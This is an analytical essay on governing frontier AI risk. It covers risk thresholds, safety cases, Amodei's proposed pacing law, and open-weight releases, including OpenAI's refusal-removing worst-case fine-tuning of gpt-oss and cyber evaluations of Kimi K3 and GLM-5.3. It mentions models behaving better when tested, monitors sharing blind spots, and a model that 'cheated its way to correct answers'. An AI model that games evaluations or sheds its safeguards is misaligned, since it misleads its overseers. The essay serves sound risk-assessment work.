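A risk threshold is the highest acceptable probability of a given harm. Aviation regulators require that a failure that would destroy an airliner be expected less than about once in a billion flight hours. They can apply this limit because manufacturers have decades of records on how often parts fail, and because the design of a certified aircraft changes only with approval. AI developers have only a few years of records, mostly about models they have since replaced. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung accept this limitation in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024). They advise companies to state how much risk is tolerable and use that to choose capability thresholds, but to base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds, which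 they can test models against.

Probabilistic risk assessment, developed largely for nuclear power, breaks a disaster into a chain of smaller failures and multiplies their probabilities. It requires failure rates for the parts and knowledge of which failures tend to occur together. Suppose an AI monitor misses one harmful act in 100, and a second monitor with the same miss rate checks everything the first one passes. Only one act in 10,000 gets past both if their mistakes are independent, but far more do if they share blind spots. Companies do use AI models to monitor other AI models, and nobody has good figures on how far their mistakes overlap. Unlike a pump, an AI model may also behave better when it is being tested, so the measured failure rates may be too low. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto et al., 2025) uses the method to make analysts search systematically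 for hazards and write down their reasoning, with expert judgement in place of measured failure rates. This is useful for finding gaps, but the final number deserves much less trust than one for a reactor.

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain made them compulsory for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988. The method is attractive for AI because it does not require long failure records, but it depends on engineers who understand how the system can fail and a reviewer willing to reject the case. Without them, a safety case can be worse than none. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a recent safety case, but the official inquiry found that the people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because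 it had flown for decades.

In *Safety Cases* (2024), Clymer and colleagues sort arguments that an AI system is safe into four kinds. A developer can argue that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it, that it would behave well even if it could do harm, or that trustworthy AI advisers judge it safe. The argument from inability is the easiest to test, but it weakens with every generation of models. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. He therefore expects that companies under commercial pressure would carry on as before with a stamp of approval. The Nimrod case suggests he is right to worry. Still, Anthropic's August report is already much like a safety case, and because it set out its claims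 one by one, METR could say which it doubted.

### Amodei's plan and its critics

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a federal law on 30 November 2026. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but wants AI development to go slowly enough for safety work to keep up. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile account, sets out his five principles in detail:

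- developers assess the risks before they train a frontier model or use it internally, as well as before release;
- government agencies or licensed outsiders test the models, and the government can block training, internal use or release if the risk is unacceptable;
- outside evaluators work inside each company with access like an employee's, as bank supervisors do;
- a developer waits, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones;
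- an agency sets safety requirements for each level of capability, and blocks models that reach the level without meeting them.

The last of these matters most for preventing permanent harm. The agency could act because the safeguards were missing, without having to show that disaster was close. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, as participants in the Wingspread conference wanted. The American permitting law signed three days later does the opposite for physical projects.

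Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. If a company needs four months to build its next model, and each model halves the time needed for the one after, ten generations would take about eight months. With a 90-day wait before each new model can help build its successor, they would take about 35 months. This example exaggerates the effect, because the company could keep working with its older models during the wait. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI thinks the proposed waits are too short to stop progress from accelerating dramatically. As a stopgap, Westover would bar developers from using any model less than six months old for AI research. He says that planning to stop only when a model proves dangerous is like driving at a cliff and braking near the edge.

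David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that big companies would use the rules to keep out smaller ones. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, quote his argument that assessments and audits are fixed costs, which a large laboratory with one family of models can afford and the makers of many small custom models can't. The strength of this argument depends on which models the law covers. Hot Air published the complaint that draft legislation from Anthropic covered models trained with 10²⁵ calculations, when today's frontier models use about 10²⁷. A threshold at 1% of the frontier would cover many firms that pose no comparable danger. Raising it close to the frontier would exempt nearly all of them and remove most of Sacks's objection.

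Charlie Bullock of LawAI suspects Anthropic of wanting too little regulation. In a public post quoted by Common Dreams, he agreed with many of the essay's proposals. But he pointed out that the only bill the company's lobbyists had promoted would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only if catastrophic harm was imminent. Amodei now says that states should be free to go further in most areas. Bullock proposes a fair test, which is for somebody to write the bill that the essay describes and see whether Anthropic supports it.

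### What delay costs and what it could teach

If AI is going to cure diseases, slowing it down means some people will die who could have been saved. About 15 million people die in any 90 days. Suppose that AI would eventually prevent a tenth of such deaths, and that a 90-day wait delays this by the full 90 days. The wait would then lead to 1.5 million deaths, a serious loss if it achieves nothing. With just over 8 billion people alive, the wait would have to reduce the chance of extinction by about one in 5,500 to save as many lives as are lost, before counting anyone not yet born. The estimate of deaths is probably too high for Amodei's version, in which hospitals could use the new model during the wait and only its use in building the next one is held back.

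Delay mostly harms people who are alive now or will be born soon. A cure that came three months late would hardly affect someone born in 200 years, although she might be slightly poorer. If the economy grows by 2% a year and all growth is set back by 90 days, her income is about 0.5% lower. Nick Bostrom argued in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that every year's delay in spreading through space forgoes an enormous number of possible lives, but that reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. His figures depend on counting merely possible people in full, which many philosophers reject. Even without that assumption, the harm from a delay looks small compared with a permanent loss, but accepting it makes sense only if the delay makes that loss less likely. It might not, if a less careful developer or a hostile government used the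 time to catch up. To address this, Amodei proposes tighter controls on chip exports to China.

So the case for a wait depends on what people could learn or fix during it. Amodei says it would allow longer safety tests, better safeguards and more human involvement, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026). The model could also do ordinary work during the wait, which would be a useful trial. Suppose it completes a million tasks a day for 90 days, and monitors that miss nothing find no serious misbehaviour. Dividing 3 by the number of tasks, a standard statistical rule, gives an upper limit on the failure rate of about one in 30 million, with 95% confidence. At that limit, the model could still fail seriously about 33 times in a billion AI research tasks. The trial also would not reveal a fault that appears only in AI research, because the wait forbids that work. Evaluators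 would have to simulate it in a sandbox, and the model may recognise the simulation.

Some problems would take longer to find than the longest wait Amodei suggests. The gap in Anthropic's biology filters lasted eleven months, almost four times as long. In September, The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quoted him as saying that an extra year or two for alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. One wait would provide much less time than that, though repeated waits would add up. No test of a model in its first 90 days can show whether a government will still answer to its citizens after thirty years of relying on it. Somebody would have to keep watching the institutions after the model had passed.

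According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait itself. The company has also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve alignment and protect its model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. A wait has option value only while the developer can still act on a bad result, which it can't do if somebody has copied the weights during the wait.

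## Releasing AI model weights, a decision that cannot be undone

Some developers publish their models' weights, which lets anyone download a model, run it on their own computers and alter it. A closed model stays on its developer's servers and customers use it over the internet, so the developer can add a filter, ban a user or withdraw the model. A developer that publishes weights gives up those powers permanently, just as nobody could have collected the engineered bacteria in California after spraying them.

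### Why nobody can recall a published model

Training the larger of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models took 2.1 million hours of computing on high-end chips. The model file is about 65 gigabytes, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), and fits on a cheap memory stick. A website can delete its copy, but people who have already downloaded the file can keep sharing it. *Background*, a chapter of a 2024 report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), gives the example of the French company Mistral, which published a model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system designed so that no single party controls it.

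Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but further training can easily undo this. OpenAI found that a short extra round of training cut gpt-oss's refusals to almost zero without making the model less capable. Users also get round the safeguards of closed models, but the developer can then fix the fault for everyone at once. A corrected open-weight model reaches only the people who choose to download it, and an attacker will keep the old one. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) concludes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that publishing a model with dangerous abilities creates a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

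Governments have some control over the largest models. Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights, and few people own machines that can run it, so officials could put pressure on the data centres that run it. This control doesn't last long, though. A 2025 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found that models small enough for a home computer catch up with the best models within a year.

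Releasing a model's weights is irreversible, but the resulting harm may not be. Programmers can fix the software flaws that a published model exploits, so the model becomes less useful for hacking as people install the fixes. Nobody can patch the human body in the same way, so a model that could help someone make a dangerous pathogen would stay dangerous until there was a vaccine or another defence, possibly into the lifetimes of people not yet born.

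### OpenAI's worst-case test

Developers used to assess an open-weight release mainly by checking how often the model refused unsafe requests. This tests the published version, but a determined attacker would use an altered one. Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI therefore made its own altered version, as Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*.

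The researchers imagined an adversary who was skilled in machine learning, could collect specialist data and had at least a million dollars to spend on computing, but could not build such a model from scratch. Acting as this adversary, they trained the model to stop refusing requests. They then trained one version in biology, using web searches and expert material, and another in hacking, using 264 practice challenges.

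The first question was whether such an adversary could raise the model to the level OpenAI calls "High", which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in making a known biological threat. On one of the company's biology tests, the altered model scored one point higher than o3, a closed OpenAI model rated below High. It scored lower than o3 on the others. It answered written questions well but was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. The hacking training made little difference, and no model completed any of the simulated network attacks unaided. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model did not reach High.

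The other question was whether gpt-oss would add much to the open models people could already download. The non-profit SecureBio found that the altered version scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model. But two more Chinese models, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, came out during the assessment, and OpenAI's follow-up tests found them competitive with the altered gpt-oss. OpenAI concluded that its release would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology. That conclusion rested partly on competitors' recent releases, which did not make gpt-oss itself any safer.

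The comparison put gpt-oss at a disadvantage in one respect. OpenAI did not give the rival models the same malicious training, so their scores probably understate how harmful they could be in the worst case.

METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang reviewed the method. They read a draft and some unpublished details, and could question the team for an hour. OpenAI acted on 11 of the reviewers' 22 recommendations, including 9 of the 12 marked most urgent. One urgent suggestion it declined was to let the model make several attempts in every test and keep the best. OpenAI had tried this in some tests and expected little gain from doing it in the rest.

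Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was small and that attackers with better supporting software might get more out of the model. The release is also permanent. Someone in 2030 will be able to apply that year's training methods to the same file, so a worst case measured with August 2025 methods may not remain the worst case.

### Chinese models in 2026

Moonshot opened Kimi K3 to customers on its own servers on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, British and American government testers published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They gave the model 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. It never took full control, whereas the best closed models did so for about 20 of the flaws. In a simulated attack on a company network, it got through 17 of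 the 32 steps on average and finished the attack once in ten tries. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The assessment was useful, but it left only four days to act on it before the weights were due.

Moonshot removed material about hacking from the training data for its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the model scored 81.0% on the company's hacking test, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the precautions. Kimi K3.1 Pro was still better at hacking than its predecessor.

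Filtering seems to have worked better for Moonshot than for OpenAI, which roughly halved some of the biology data for gpt-oss and found no clear effect on its biology scores. But Moonshot's comparison doesn't show how much of the missing ability an attacker could restore by training the published model on hacking data.

Moonshot said it aimed not to publish weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Taken literally, this limit is loose because the frontier includes closed models. The company could publish a model far more dangerous than any other open one, as long as some closed model was even more capable.

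Outsiders tested another Chinese model, GLM-5.3 from Z.ai, after its release in August. Anthropic, a competitor, reported that GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on the same Chrome flaws, compared with 56 for its own Mythos Preview (Kumari, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, 2026). The security company Irregular gave GLM-5.3 13 attack scenarios. The model refused none and completed three, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model (Help Net Security, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, 2026). People who defend computer networks can take warning from these findings, which came too late to affect the release.

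### What one more release adds

When OpenAI compared gpt-oss with other open models, it was estimating marginal risk, the danger that a release adds to what already exists. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), written for President Biden under an executive order, adopts this as its main test. A risk counts as marginal only if it is:

- greater than the risk from comparable closed models;
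- greater than the risk from other technology, such as search engines or much smaller AI models;
- additional to the risk from weights that are already public.

If a search engine already finds clear instructions for making an explosive, an open model that repeats them adds no risk. Considering only the risk a model adds keeps regulators from treating open models more strictly than equally risky alternatives. But NTIA adds that having unsafe systems already available does not make it wise to publish another.

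In *Policy Approaches and Recommendations*, NTIA advised against restricting open weights for the time being. It wanted the government to monitor the field and keep the option of restricting some kinds of model later. This preserves the government's choices about future models but not about published ones. NTIA recognised that, because most research uses models that have already been released, evidence strong enough to justify restricting a model might appear only after its release.

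The main objection to the marginal test is that small additions accumulate. Suppose the best open model gives an untrained person a 1% chance of completing some dangerous project, and each new release makes that chance a tenth larger. The first assessor reports a rise from 1% to 1.1% and calls it insignificant. After 24 releases the chance is almost 10%, yet the last assessor also reports a rise of less than one percentage point. Although every assessment is accurate, none shows the nearly tenfold increase. The same problem arises when fifty small waste pits over one aquifer are each reviewed separately.

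The test can also fail with only two developers. If both are about to publish equally dangerous models, each can say that its own release adds nothing because the other's will be available anyway.

Events in the summer of 2026 followed a similar pattern. GLM-5.2, published in June, completed 11 steps of the simulated network attack on average, and Kimi K3 completed 17 in July. Kimi K3 built no complete exploits for the Chrome flaws, but a month later GLM-5.3 built them in about 12% of its attempts. That comparison is rough because different organisations tested the two models. Still, comparing each model only with the one before would have missed how much open models improved in three months.

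The marginal test suits a single decision, as its defenders can argue. If equally capable weights are already public, withholding another set prevents little harm and loses whatever good the model would have done. But the test should not be the only one. Wallace and colleagues themselves recommend also considering absolute risk, so that a series of releases cannot reach a dangerous level through small steps. OpenAI did this by asking whether gpt-oss could reach the High level.

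An assessor could also keep the baseline fixed. In the example, if developers published one model a month, comparing each with the best open model of two years earlier would reveal the tenfold rise. With a fixed baseline, the developer whose release crosses the threshold takes the blame, even though earlier releases contributed just as much. That is unfair, but allowing every release would be worse if the harm is permanent.

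Each release also gives people an argument for the next. In *On Kimi K3*, Mowshowitz mocks the reasoning that companies should release a bigger genie because one is already out of the bottle.

### What people gain from open weights

Users of an open model can keep their data on their own computers, adapt the model to a particular task and pay only for the computing. Running AISI's simulated network attack cost about $85 with two of Anthropic's closed models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another Chinese open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. Low prices help small companies check their own software, but they help attackers just as much. Open weights also increase competition, because other firms can sell access to the same model. Moonshot had so little spare computing capacity that it stopped taking new subscribers three days after unveiling Kimi K3, according to Scientific American's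 *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Because Moonshot published the weights, other firms could serve the customers it lacked the capacity to serve.

Safety researchers also benefit, since some experiments require direct access to the weights. An outside scientist can look inside an open model for hidden faults without its developer's permission.

OpenAI expects open models to be especially useful for health care in places where privacy and cost matter most. The larger gpt-oss model did nearly as well as o3 on a test of realistic medical conversations. But on a general knowledge test it scored 72% in Swahili and 62% in Yoruba, compared with 85% in French, so many people in poorer countries would get a weaker model. Local developers can improve the model by training it further on text in their own languages. With a closed model, they could do this only on the owner's terms.

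Some of these benefits could reach future generations. If one company or government controlled the only capable AI, it could cut off its critics' access or use the AI to entrench its own power. People who already have a copy of an open model can keep using it whatever its developer decides, so here irreversibility is an advantage. This protection is limited, because a would-be dictator can also download the weights and remove the model's refusals, and those who own the most computers will still get the most out of a very large model.

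Releasing a model's weights may bring benefits that last for generations, such as research findings and a wider spread of power, but the damage from one engineered epidemic may last as long. Keeping a model closed for another six months mostly postpones those benefits and leaves the choice open, so option value favours delay for models near a dangerous threshold. Option value is a much weaker reason to hold back models like gpt-oss, which scored well below such a threshold in hacking tests.

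### Using the lag

In a staged release, a developer widens access gradually, so that problems can be found before each new step. It might first sell access through its own servers, then give the weights to approved researchers, and only later publish them. The middle step is risky because a single leak makes the weights public. In 2023 the weights of Meta's LLaMA model appeared online soon after the company began sharing them with researchers.

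Moonshot used a short version of this method. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported on 23 October that the model was available through the company's servers and that the weights would follow by 4 November. That left twelve days before the weights were due, but serious research on a model's social effects takes at least weeks and sometimes years.

A developer whose model trails the frontier can also draw evidence from closed models of similar ability, which have been in use for some time. Raschka (2026) measures this lag in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* by finding the first day a publicly available closed model reached the open model's score. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, and the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

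Open models lag further behind closed ones in hacking. On 16 October, Epoch AI estimated that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind the best closed models. In July, AISI had estimated a lag of four to seven months for earlier open models, down from a range of six to ten months for most of 2025.

In six months, a developer could learn from a comparable closed model how people try to misuse it, which safeguards they get around and how quickly defenders fix the flaws the model finds. Irregular noticed that GLM-5.3 was progressing in hacking as closed models had before it, beginning with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in December 2025. Open-weight developers can therefore use closed models to predict, to some extent, what open ones will soon do, but they need access to their competitors' incident records, which companies publish only in part.

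Records from closed models will also understate the danger, because these models usually run with filters and monitoring that an attacker would remove from an open one. The lag before release is most useful if the developer decides beforehand what evidence would make it cancel the release. A developer that has already promised the weights by a certain date will find it harder to act on that evidence.

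One developer's caution may not prevent irreversible harm. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of its hacking ability. In June, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that open models were making such restrictions pointless. In August, GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview on Chrome flaws.

But the four months in between still had some value. AISI describes the lag as time for defenders to use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have an equivalent without safeguards. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox fixes into working attacks before users received the update, at a cost of about $1,000 each, so defenders need to be quick. Four months would probably help less against a pathogen, because preparing laboratories and vaccine factories takes much longer than updating software.

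A limit on releasing model weights would only delay releases unless it bound every developer able to cross it. In October, China proposed rules that would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict exports of tools for finding software flaws. Similar rules in the United States would cover most of the other leading developers. Even then, a developer outside the rules could publish the weights of an equally capable model a few months later, and nobody could recall them.
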